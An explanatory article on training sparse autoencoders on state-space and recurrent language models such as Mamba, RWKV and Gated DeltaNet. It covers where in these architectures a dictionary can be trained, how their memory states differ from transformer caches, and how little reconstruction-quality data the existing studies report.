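# Sparse autoencoders on state-space and recurrent language models

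## What are sparse autoencoders, and how do recurrent language models differ from transformers?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out what that activity represents. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes long vectors of numbers called activations. A single number in such a vector seldom has a clear meaning. The SAE rebuilds the vector as a sum of a few *features* out of many thousands. A researcher can then collect the passages on which one feature is active and try to name what they share. The feature directions that an SAE learns form its *dictionary*.

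Researchers developed the method on transformers, the architecture of most language models. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces its growth from small models in 2023 to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024. State-space models such as Mamba and recurrent models such as RWKV pass information between tokens differently from transformers, by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it at every token. Some widely used open models now mix layers of this kind with transformer layers. Only a few studies have evidence on whether dictionaries work as well on these models and whether the models contain the same features as transformers.

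### Superposition and the SAE

A neuron is one entry of an activation vector. Many neurons are poor units to study because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Shu and colleagues describe one neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The likely cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction that runs across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The slight overlap between these directions does little harm because any one passage involves few of the features that the model can represent.

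An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from activations alone. Its *encoder* turns an activation x into a vector of feature activations f, and its *decoder* turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Column i of W_dec, called the *atom* of feature i, is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The vector f has many more entries than x. For example, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which compares Mamba with a transformer, used 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers, 32 times as many.

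Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the experimenter chooses. This penalty pushes most of the activations to zero. Without it, an SAE with more features than input dimensions could copy its input without separating anything. Training also commonly fixes every atom's length at 1. Otherwise the optimiser could shrink all the activations, lengthen the atoms to compensate, and lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

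For example, suppose an activation has only three numbers, x = (1.86, 2.48, 1.1), all biases are zero, and only two features are active. Feature A has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 3. Feature B has direction (0, 0, 1) and activation 1. The reconstruction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.8, 2.4, 1.0). The squared error is 0.02, compared with a squared length of 10.82 for x. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × (3 + 1) = 0.8, so the loss is 0.82.

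Activations of 3.1 and 1.1 would have rebuilt x exactly, but with a higher loss of 0.84, so the loss is lowest at activations that rebuild x slightly wrong. This shrinkage bias arises because the L1 penalty grows with the size of activations as well as their number. A *TopK* SAE avoids the bias because its encoder keeps the K largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty term. Studies of recurrent models have used both L1 and TopK SAEs.

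### Measures of quality

Four numbers recur in reports on dictionaries.

- **L0** is the average number of features active per token. For the one token above it is 2. In a TopK SAE the experimenter sets it directly by choosing K.
- **Explained variance** is 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖², where the sums run over many tokens and x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect dictionary scores 1. One that always returned the mean would score 0.
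- **Loss recovered** concerns the model's predictions. The experimenter runs the language model three times: untouched, with x̂ in place of x, and with zeros in place of x (some studies use the mean). The score is (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original), where each L is the model's average prediction loss.
- **Dead features** never activate, or almost never, on a large sample of text. They take up room in the dictionary and do no work.

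Loss recovered can easily make a reconstruction look better than it is. The score uses a baseline in which zeros replace the residual stream (the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to). This makes predictions so bad that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 untouched, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with zeros. The score is (11.0 − 3.2) / (11.0 − 3.0), or 97.5%. The 0.2 increase in loss is often more informative.

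There is also a trade-off between low L0 and accurate reconstruction, since more active features reduce the error. A comparison between two architectures means little unless their dictionaries have similar L0 and size. A dictionary can also do well on all four measures even if its features make no sense to people.

### From a growing cache to a fixed-size state

In a transformer, attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Each attention layer computes a *key* and a *value* vector for every token and stores both in the key-value cache, which grows with every token. At a new token, the layer computes a *query*, compares it with all the stored keys, and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) attribute both the strength and the inefficiency of attention to the fact that it does not compress the context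 at all.

A recurrent layer does compress it. The simplest modern version is linear attention, which drops the softmax function that attention uses to turn matches into weights, and adds each token's key and value to a single matrix S:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

Here k_t v_tᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row m and column n is the m-th number in the key times the n-th number in the value. The output o_t equals the sum of (k_i · q_t) v_i over all tokens i so far. This is again a sum of values weighted by the match between key and query, but the model computes it from a single matrix that combines all the tokens so far. The matrix stays the same size, so each new token takes the same time and memory however long the text is.

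Values stored in the same matrix can interfere with each other. If all keys are perpendicular and of length 1, a query equal to one key returns exactly the value stored with it, but a matrix with 128 key dimensions has room for only 128 such keys. Beyond that, memory collisions are inevitable (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024, *Gated Delta Networks*), and a query returns a blend of values. The matrix doesn't record which token contributed what, whereas an attention cache keeps a separate entry for each token.

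Recurrent networks are older than transformers, and the LSTM of 1997 already had gates that control what to keep. But its gates depended on the network's previous state, so training had to process a text one step at a time. In the newer designs, the gates depend only on each layer's inputs, and training can process many positions in parallel.

### One Mamba block, step by step

Gu and Dao describe Mamba's state channel by channel rather than as one matrix of keys and values. A Mamba block has several parts besides the state. The sizes below are for Mamba-130m, a small public model used in much of the SAE work. It has 24 blocks and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token.

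1. **Input projection.** The block takes a normalised copy of the residual vector and maps it to two vectors of 1,536 numbers each. One goes on through the steps below; the other waits to act as a gate.
2. **Short convolution.** Each of the 1,536 channels becomes a weighted sum of its own values at the current token and the three before it, followed by a smooth nonlinearity (SiLU). Call the result c_t.
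3. **Selective state update.** Every channel has its own small state h of N numbers. From c_t the block computes a step size Δ_t for each channel and two vectors, B_t and C_t, that all channels share. Each channel then updates its state as h_t = exp(Δ_t A) ⊙ h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t c_t, where A holds learned negative numbers and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. (Gu and Dao derive a longer factor for the input term, of which Δ_t B_t is the first-order form.)
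4. **Readout.** Each channel outputs the inner product of C_t with its state, plus a learned multiple of c_t that bypasses the state.
5. **Gate.** The block multiplies the result, entry by entry, with the gate vector from step 1 after a SiLU.
6. **Output projection.** A matrix maps the 1,536 numbers back to 768.
7. **Addition.** The block adds these 768 numbers to the residual stream, where the next block reads them.

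The word "selective" refers to step 3. In earlier state-space models, Δ, B and C were the same at every token, so the layer could not store one word and skip another. Gu and Dao show the effect of this change in the simplest case, with one state number per channel and A = −1. The update becomes h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t, where x_t is the channel's input and the gate g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x_t. The new input almost entirely replaces the state when g_t is near 1, and the state barely changes when g_t is near 0.

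Only steps 2 and 3 move information between tokens. The convolution may account for much of a layer's recall ability. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) trained one-layer toy models on a synthetic task, looking up 32 key-value pairs, with and without the convolution. Adding it raised accuracy from 0.15 to 0.59 in a Mamba-2 layer and from 0.52 to 0.98 in a Gated DeltaNet layer. Most of the gap in Gated DeltaNet closed when they tuned the learning rate for each version, so part of the effect is that the convolution makes training easier.

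Mamba combines the roles of a transformer's alternating attention and feed-forward sublayers in a single type of block. Two Mamba blocks therefore correspond to one transformer layer, which is why Mamba-130m has 24 blocks while Pythia-160M, the transformer researchers usually compare it with, has 12 layers of the same width.

### Rules for updating the state

Later architectures differ mainly in step 3, in how old content leaves the state and how new content enters. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, has a matrix state for each of several parallel heads. In the notation of Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, its rule is:

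S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

At each token, the layer computes α_t and β_t, both numbers between 0 and 1, from its input. The decay α_t shrinks the whole matrix. The factor I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ removes a fraction β_t of what the matrix returns for the unit-length key k_t. The last term, β_t k_t v_tᵀ, is the *write*, which stores the new value under that key. Removing the old value before storing the new one is called the *delta rule*.

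For example, suppose a state with two key and two value dimensions stores the value (4, 0) in its first row and (0, 3) in its second, and the new token has key (1, 0) and value (0, 2), with α_t = β_t = 1. The update replaces the first row with (0, 2) and leaves the second unchanged. Plain linear attention would add the new value to the old one, making the first row (4, 2).

Mamba-2 has decay but no delta rule. In Mamba, each channel is in effect its own head. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, widened each head to 64 or 128 channels and simplified the decay to one number per head. This made the model slightly less expressive but much faster to train, which allowed a state at least eight times as large. Mamba-2 can only clear a stale entry by shrinking every entry in the head by the same factor.

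The older RWKV-4 (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023, *RWKV*) keeps two running sums per channel instead of a matrix state: a numerator n of weighted values and a denominator d of the weights alone. Their ratio, with an extra weight for the current token, gives a weighted average of past values. The decay differs between channels but is the same for every token and text. RWKV-4 replaces the convolution with *token shift*, which blends each token's input with the previous token's.

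RWKV-7 resembles Gated DeltaNet more closely than earlier RWKV models do. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each key channel its own decay w_t and its own removal strength a_t, and allows the layer to remove content at a different key, κ_t, from the one at which it writes.

| Architecture | Update of the state | What removes old content |
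|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 | n_t = e^(−w) ⊙ n_{t−1} + e^(k_t) ⊙ v_t; d_t = e^(−w) ⊙ d_{t−1} + e^(k_t) | Fixed decay per channel |
| Mamba | h_t = exp(Δ_t A) ⊙ h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t c_t | Input-dependent decay per state entry |
| Mamba-2 | S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ | Input-dependent decay per head |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ | Decay per head, and removal at the current key |
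| RWKV-7 | S_t = (diag(w_t) − (a_t ⊙ κ_t) κ_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ | Decay per key channel, and removal at a separate key |

In the table, every matrix state has keys along the rows and values along the columns. Some of the papers use the reverse layout.

These choices affect what a state still contains after a few thousand tokens. Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same data and tested whether they could retrieve the value from one key-value pair hidden in a long text. With repetitive filler and 8,000 tokens, Mamba-2 returned the value 30% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 92%, and DeltaNet, which has the delta rule but no decay, 99%. With real essays as filler and 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet fell to 19%, while Mamba-2 reached 56% and Gated DeltaNet 92%. Mamba-2 had lost the stored value to decay in the repetitive text, whereas DeltaNet, without decay, had filled its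 state with information from the essays. Even Gated DeltaNet dropped to 30% on the essays at 8,000 tokens.

### How large the states are

In Mamba-130m, each of a block's 1,536 channels has N = 16 state numbers, for a total of 24,576, or 32 times the length of the residual vector. An attention layer of Pythia-160M stores 1,536 numbers per token, 768 for the key and 768 for the value. Its cache becomes larger than the Mamba block's state after 16 tokens and holds about 3.1 million numbers at 2,048 tokens, the sequence length used to train both models.

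The recurrent state is small in RWKV-4. Its 169-million-parameter model stores 3,840 numbers per layer, in five vectors of 768: the two running sums, the previous inputs that the two token shifts need, and a helper for numerical precision. RWKV-7 stores a 64 × 64 matrix in every head. The Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5 have far larger states. Modular's *pipelines.architectures.qwen3 5*, a documentation page for software that runs the model, lists default key and value dimensions of 128, so each head holds a matrix of 16,384 numbers. With the default 48 value heads, a layer holds 786,432.

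Sizes like these make the ordinary SAE recipe harder to apply. At 32 features per input dimension, a decoder for a 768-number residual vector has about 19 million weights, while one for a single flattened 128 × 128 head would have about 8.6 billion. Choosing where in the layer to train a dictionary is therefore a practical decision as well as a conceptual one.

### Hybrid models

A *hybrid model* is a language model that mixes recurrent layers with attention layers to compensate for the weakness in retrieval just described. On six retrieval tasks with real documents, Yang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 30.6% for pure Gated DeltaNet, 37.0% for a transformer and 39.0% for a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention. The window spanned 2,000 tokens, about the length of the test documents, so the hybrid's attention layers could reach nearly all of the text. The hybrid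 scored slightly higher than the transformer even though it had fewer attention layers.

The Qwen team at Alibaba adopted this design for large open models. Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, judged the model not very competitive. It did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 32B, though it was trained on fewer than half as many tokens. Qwen3.5 extended the design to 397 billion parameters in February 2026, which Marie saw as evidence that Gated DeltaNet can scale.

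The small versions use the same layout. The 0.8-billion-parameter model repeats a group of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer six times, according to the model card quoted in Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.5 Brings Native Multimodality and Long Context to Small Open Models*. So 18 of its 24 layers have no attention pattern to inspect. In those layers, information passes from earlier tokens to later ones only through a state matrix or a convolution four tokens wide.

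## Where in a recurrent model can a dictionary be trained?

Researchers can train an SAE on any activation a model computes at every token. In a transformer, they usually choose the residual stream or the output of an attention or feed-forward sublayer. A recurrent block has similar vectors, but it also has a recurrent state. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), earlier work on transformers leaves open questions such as how recurrent states store information and whether they exhibit superposition.

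The choice of site limits what a dictionary can describe and what its atoms can change. The table lists the sites in order of computation in a Mamba block, with sizes for Mamba-130m.

| Site | Information present | Size per token | Atom | What an edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream between blocks | The current token, plus everything that earlier blocks have added at its position | 768 | Vector | All later blocks at this token and, through their states, at later tokens |
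| Input to one block | The same vector, normalised | 768 | Vector | This block's output now, and its state from here on |
| After the convolution | A blend of the block's inputs at this token and the three before it | 1,536 | Vector | The write, the step size and the readout |
| Single write | What this token adds to the state | 24,576 entries, fixed by 1,552 numbers | Rank-1 matrix | This token's contribution to current and later readouts |
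| State | What remains of all writes so far | 24,576 | Vector of 24,576 numbers, or a matrix | All readouts from here on, until the edit decays |
| After the readout | What this token reads from the state, plus the bypass | 1,536 | Vector | This block's output at this token |
| After the gate | The readout, rescaled channel by channel | 1,536 | Vector | This block's output at this token |
| Block output | What the block adds to the residual stream | 768 | Vector | The residual stream from here on, but not this block's own state |

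### The residual stream and the whole block

The residual stream is the easiest site to start with. It has the same form in Mamba, RWKV and transformers, so one training recipe works for all of them and the results are easy to compare. But it mixes information from several sources, so an SAE trained on it does not show whether an active feature came from the current token, from a block several layers back, or from an earlier token through a block's state.

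A dictionary trained on a block's output captures only what that block contributes to the residual stream. Editing the output changes what later blocks receive but not the block's own state, so the same block will still read the unedited content at the next token. To change the state as well, a researcher has to edit the block's input. The edit must apply to a copy that only this block receives, or it will also alter the residual stream for every later block.

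Mamba has no separate feed-forward sublayer, so *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* treats the whole block as one unit, using a sparse network to predict the block's output from its input. RWKV is more convenient because each layer has two modules, and a dictionary can go between them. The first, time-mixing, contains the recurrence, and the second, channel-mixing, resembles a transformer's feed-forward sublayer (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*).

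### Inside the block

The vector after the convolution is the last one before the state. The block also computes the step size Δ and the vectors B and C from it, so adding an atom there changes what the block writes to the state, how strongly it writes it, and what it reads back at that token.

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made edits of this kind in Mamba-370m, which has 48 blocks. Each prompt names three friends and breaks off just before saying who received something from two of them, so the correct continuation is the third friend's name. They averaged the input to block 39's state update over 50 to 100 prompts for each name and position, then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for a different name. This made the model prefer the substituted name more than 95% of the time. Names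 therefore behave like directions at this site, which is the kind of structure SAEs are trained to find.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that block 39's convolution shifts each name forward by one position, so the edits had to go one token after the name. A "name" feature trained here would be active on the comma or "and" that follows the name, and a researcher who labelled features only by the tokens on which they are active would misread it. Names were also represented differently on their second appearance. The averages were interchangeable among the first three name positions, but much less so between those and the two later ones.

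The readout and the gate come after the state update. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested how much each contributes to recalling facts in Mamba-2.8b. For example, they ran the model on a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan played, then on the same prompt with Pelé's name, and copied activations from the first run into the second. They scored each copy by the share of the lost probability of "basketball" that it restored. Across 400 facts, copying block outputs had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Copying readouts had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt.

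The readout still seems to matter at the subject's name. In a further test, Sharma and colleagues restored the residual vector at that token but held the readouts at their values from the Pelé run. The recovery fell considerably, and it also fell when they held the gates instead. The block multiplies the readout by the gate, and the model seems to need both at this token. A dictionary trained on the readout alone would miss the gate's contribution, while one trained after the gate would be trained on the product of the two.

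A matrix maps the 1,536 numbers in the vector after the gate to 768, so at least half of the dimensions at this site have no effect on anything later. An SAE trained to reduce squared error will still use features to reconstruct those dimensions if they vary enough, which raises explained variance but not loss recovered.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for layers of Mamba-130m that force information through a narrow set of parameters. They chose layer 20 (of layers 0 to 23) and traced much of the effect to the bias term in the step size Δ. Ablating this bias shifted the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of 813, compared with 1.0 for the layers on either side. Δ is therefore important to how the model works, but the bias is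 the same at every token, so it cannot carry information about the text. Whether the part of Δ that does vary would be a good site inside the block for training a dictionary remains open.

Sunku Mohan and colleagues also searched layer 20 for activations that vary strongly with the input, and kept 668 of the 768, which is most of them. The total of 768 matches the width of the residual stream rather than the 1,536 channels of the readout, so it is unclear exactly what they measured. When they multiplied the selected activations by fixed factors, accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark stayed at its baseline of 72.5%. The same treatment in layers 18, 19, 21 and 22 lowered it to between 59% and 69%. Scaling therefore did less harm in layer 20 than in the neighbouring layers, which is weak evidence that useful information is concentrated there. However, the paper elsewhere reports a large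 gain on the same benchmark. The network they call a sparse autoencoder compresses 768 numbers to 230, so it has no dictionary wider than its input.

### The state and the single write

The state contains what remains of the whole text so far, including information not yet read out at any token, whereas every other site in the table belongs to one token or a few neighbouring ones. Edits to the state also persist, which Paulo and colleagues used when they steered chat-tuned versions of Mamba-2.8b and the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5. They took the average difference in activation between answers that showed some behaviour and answers that did not, and added a multiple of it during generation. They added this vector at every token in the residual stream, but adding it to the state once, at the end of the prompt, was enough to make RWKV-5 tell a story in French, for example.

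Steering with both the residual stream and the state at once changed behaviour slightly more than steering with one alone, but less than the two separate effects combined. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because changing the residual stream already alters the states in later layers. The two sites therefore overlap, and a dictionary trained on the state would partly duplicate one trained on the residual stream.

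The write has the same shape as the state, but far fewer numbers determine it. In Mamba, its entry for channel e and state position n is Δ_e c_e B_n (omitting the token index), so the write is the outer product of a vector of 1,536 numbers (Δ times c, channel by channel) and the 16 numbers of B. Together these make up the 1,552 numbers in the table. In a Gated DeltaNet head with 128 key and 128 value dimensions, 256 numbers determine all 16,384 entries. A matrix of this form has rank 1, and a dictionary can also use rank-1 atoms, as Young (2026) does in *WriteSAE*.

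The most precise edit is to a single write, because it replaces only what one token stored. The layer computes its decay and keys from its input, not its state, so at later tokens it will shrink or remove the edited content just as it would have the original.

### A value that the layer stores but does not read

A dictionary on the state could capture information that one on the residual stream could not, for example in a linear-attention layer with two key dimensions, two value dimensions and no decay. If the layer writes the value (3, 0) under the key (1, 0) at the first token and (0, 2) under (0, 1) at the second, the state has (3, 0) as its first row and (0, 2) as its second.

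A third token arrives with the query (1, 0). The layer multiplies the first row by 1 and the second by 0, and returns (3, 0). The output would be the same if the second token had written (0, 50), so an SAE on the residual stream at the third token cannot get the second token's value from this layer, no matter how wide it is or how well it reconstructs. An SAE on the state at the same token receives all four numbers, including the 2.

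Running a residual-stream SAE at every position could still be enough if the aim is to find out what a passage contains. The layer computed the value (0, 2) from the residual stream at the second token, perhaps with some help from neighbouring tokens through the convolution, so an SAE applied there may well have had a feature active for the same content. Another layer may also have stored that content and may read it at the third token.

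The feature at the earlier position doesn't show whether the content is still in memory. Suppose the layer halves its state at every token. Ten tokens later, the 2 has shrunk to about 0.002, but the feature at the second token is the same as it would be without the decay. The main reason to train a dictionary on the state is to answer questions like this, about what the model still has available at a given moment. In real layers the separation is also less clean, because queries and keys overlap. With the query (1, 0.1), the output would be (3, 0.2), and a trace of the second value would reach the residual stream.

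In block 39 of Mamba-370m, the state carries the name to the end of the prompt, but the block's output affects the answer almost only at the last token. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the block's state with the state from a prompt with a different name, the answer changed for any replacement between the token after the name and the end of the prompt. When they replaced the block's output instead, the answer changed only if they did so at the last token. In a separate analysis of the connections between blocks, cutting all of block 39's outgoing connections except those at the last token lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. These tests measure effects on the answer, so the block's output at the tokens in between could still contain some trace of the names.

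### Problems with flattening the state

The obvious way to train a dictionary on a state is to flatten the matrix into one long vector and apply the usual recipe. The decoder then becomes very large, with 8.6 billion weights for one 128 × 128 head in the earlier example. The training data also takes a lot of storage. Young used 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens to train on the states of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each Gated DeltaNet layer in that model has 16 such heads, so saving every state of a single layer over that text would take about 2.7 terabytes at two bytes per number.

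Much of this data would be nearly duplicate, because each state is the previous one, slightly decayed, plus one write. If the previous state is multiplied by 0.99 at each token and the writes are unrelated, successive states have a correlation of 0.99, and the newest write accounts for only 2% of the state's variance. A dictionary could miss the newest write at every token and still reach an explained variance of 0.98. Its features would also be hard to name by the usual method of collecting the tokens on which they are active. Content takes 69 tokens to decay to half its size, so a feature would stay active long after the word that caused it.

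Some trained models have far slower decay. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) measured how much of what the first token writes to the state remains later in a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters. Of the first eight heads in layer 38, three still retained more than 99% of it after 8,000 tokens. Sampling states far apart in the text would help in heads with faster decay, but in heads like these even distant states from the same document share most of their content.

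Another difficulty is that an atom can blend several writes. Flattened, the state in the example above is (3, 0, 0, 2). A dictionary with one atom per write would rebuild it with activations of 3 and 2, which add up to 5. A single atom in the direction of (3, 0, 0, 2) would do the same with an activation of about 3.6. If the two writes usually occur together in this proportion, an L1 penalty favours the blended atom, and a TopK SAE can use it to represent both writes with one active atom instead of two. Residual-stream SAEs can also merge features that occur together, but a state combines writes from hundreds of tokens, so there are many more opportunities for merging. As a matrix, the blended atom has rank 2, so no single write in this layer could have produced it, and using it to edit the state would change what two different tokens had stored.

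Flattening also discards the state's matrix structure. *SPARE* (2026), which speeds up linear-attention models by compressing their states, relies on the finding that these states have a low-rank structure, though an uneven one. In a low-rank matrix, a few row and column patterns can determine thousands of non-zero entries. An ordinary SAE has to learn such patterns from examples, one entry at a time.

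The practical importance of this is less certain. Young found that 80% of the features in flat SAEs were dead, compared with 32% in SAEs with matrix-shaped atoms, but attributed the gap to the encoder rather than the atoms. When Young reduced each flat atom to its closest rank-1 matrix, the resulting matrix could replace a write in Gated DeltaNet about as well as an atom trained as a rank-1 matrix, though not in Mamba-2.

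### Recovering text from the state

A different kind of autoencoder gives the most direct evidence on what Mamba's state contains. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tested which words of a text can be recovered from the state after the model has processed the text. Their encoder is a frozen, pretrained Mamba model that processes the text and passes on its final state in every layer and the convolution's buffer of the last four inputs. The decoder is a second copy of the same model that starts from that state and is trained to reproduce the text token by token.

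This autoencoder's only bottleneck is Mamba's own memory. It isn't sparse, and it has no penalty on activations and no dictionary of features. The method can therefore show that some information is recoverable from the state, but not which directions in the state represent it.

Hossain and colleagues used four models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and seven text lengths from 4 to 256 tokens, with a separate decoder for each length. They trained the decoders on about 282 million tokens from the non-copyrighted parts of the Pile, the corpus Mamba was trained on. They scored whole texts with ROUGE F1, which measures the overlap between the original and the reconstruction on a scale up to 100. For particular kinds of token, they used the omission rate, which is 25% if a token occurs four times in the originals and three times in the reconstructions.

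With the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap was 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. The 4-token result is little evidence about the recurrent state, because the convolution's buffer alone covers a text that short. Larger models generally did better on long texts, although the 790-million-parameter model did better than the largest one at 64 and 256 tokens.

The losses were uneven. On news text in chunks of 256 tokens, the omission rates were highest for numbers and, among named entities, for organisations:

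| Kind of token | 130M model | 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| Organisations | 35.8% | 12.3% |

Mathematical text was the worst affected of the sources in the Pile. At 256 tokens, the smallest model's overlap was 41.6 on mathematics problems, compared with 69.7 on ordinary web pages. Its overlap was also lower for tweets in African American Vernacular English (59.7) than for versions of the same tweets in Standard American English (65.3).

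Lack of room does not explain these losses. The smallest model passes on 737,280 values across its 24 layers, or 2,880 for each of 256 tokens. Hossain and colleagues present their results as a finding about how pretrained models use their memory, not about a limit of the architecture. They suggest that the training data is a likely factor. In a sample from the Pile, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner (words such as "the") occurred about 16,000 times. Omission rates were also higher for texts that the model predicted less well.

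Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors may come from the decoder. They argue that this is not a serious problem because their method reproduces earlier findings, such as the decline with length. Two of their tests on artificial text are reasons for more caution. On random sequences of 256 number tokens, the smallest model's overlap was only 0.5. When the text was one token repeated many times, the decoder usually produced the right token, but if there were more than four repetitions, it typically continued to the limit of 300. Neither kind of text resembles the decoder's training data, so the decoder may have failed to use information that was in the state. The decoder also grows with the model under study, which could explain part of the improvement in larger models.

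## Do dictionaries on Mamba and RWKV reconstruct as well as those on transformers?

Nobody appears to have published the measurements needed to answer this question. Several groups have trained SAEs on the residual streams of Mamba and RWKV, and the training method used for transformers needs little change, but they have released almost no figures for L0, explained variance or loss recovered.

### The training recipe

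Wang and colleagues describe the recipe in the most detail. They trained one SAE on the residual stream after each block, which makes 24 for Mamba-130m and 12 for Pythia-160M, with 24,576 features in each. The procedure was the same for both models:

1. **Collecting activations.** They cut each document to 1,024 tokens, put a start token in front and ran the language model on it. They left out the activations at the start and end tokens. Transformers often have a far larger activation at the first token than at any other, and a squared error would give it too much weight.
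2. **Shuffling.** Activations from one document are highly correlated, so a batch taken straight from a single text would have little variety. They collected activations in a buffer and shuffled it at every refill.
3. **Initialising.** They gave the atoms random directions and a length of 0.25, used the transpose of the decoder as the encoder, and set all biases to zero.
4. **Training.** The Adam optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.0008, minimised the squared error plus an L1 penalty with λ = 0.0002.

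The atoms start with a length of 0.25 so that the SAE is fairly accurate before training. At that stage, about half of the 24,576 features are active at any token. Each atom has a squared length of 1/16, so the squared lengths of the 12,288 active atoms add up to 768, or one unit for each dimension of the residual stream. At that level, the sum of the active atoms is close to the original vector. The SAE is not at all sparse yet, so training mostly has to reduce the number of active features.

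Almost none of the SAE procedure depends on the language model's architecture. The SAE's input is a vector of 768 numbers, with no information about whether attention or a recurrence produced it. However, anyone naming the features has to allow for the one-token shift that Mamba's convolution can cause.

The limit of 1,024 tokens may matter more for a recurrent model. People use such models partly for much longer texts. At token 20,000, the residual stream depends on states computed from about twenty times as much text as any in the training data. It is still unknown whether reconstruction gets worse at such positions.

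Wang and colleagues also trained SAEs with twice as many features, SAEs with TopK encoders, and SAEs on RWKV-4 and the 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Mamba and Pythia. The recipe can therefore be used on both Mamba and RWKV, and on models about twenty times larger than Mamba-130m.

### What the studies report

Wang and colleagues give no L0, explained variance, loss recovered or dead-feature rate for any of these SAEs, including those on Pythia. They must have measured the sparsity of the Mamba dictionaries, because they built a random baseline with the same sparsity, but they don't report it.

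The main results are correlations between individual features of different models. Over a quarter of Pythia's features have a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95, which is indirect evidence that the Mamba dictionaries captured something real. But a dictionary could contain thousands of well-matched features and still leave a large part of every activation unexplained.

RWKV's features had an average best correlation of only 0.49 with Pythia's, compared with 0.74 for Mamba's. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues suggested that SAE training might be responsible for RWKV's lower scores. Either a poor dictionary or a real difference between the models would produce such a gap, and fidelity figures would help to distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the SAE on Pythia's last layer was worse than those on its other layers.

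They also had GPT-4o rate how complex each feature was and how consistent its activating passages were. They used these ratings to explain the correlations and did not report an average for either model, so the ratings don't show whether Mamba's features are easier or harder to interpret than Pythia's.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE with an L1 penalty and 12,288 features on a middle layer of Mamba-130m and compares it with a ready-made 32,768-feature SAE on Pythia-70m. The paper acknowledges that the difference in width is a serious weakness. Again, it reports no figures for L0 or fidelity.

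Their similarity scores raise the possibility that the features were hardly sparse at all, which an L0 figure would have settled. For each pair of features, they divided the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. The best score of nearly every Mamba feature lay between 0.35 and 0.41. Sparse dictionaries should produce a wide spread, because two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens would score about 0.005, and well-matched ones would score close to 1. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33, close to the observed range.

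*Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* has no L0 or reconstruction figures either. It tests its sparse networks by following one feature, for food and hunger, in a four-layer Mamba trained on children's stories. Dead-feature rates are available from Young for dictionaries on the recurrent state, but not for residual-stream dictionaries on Mamba or RWKV.

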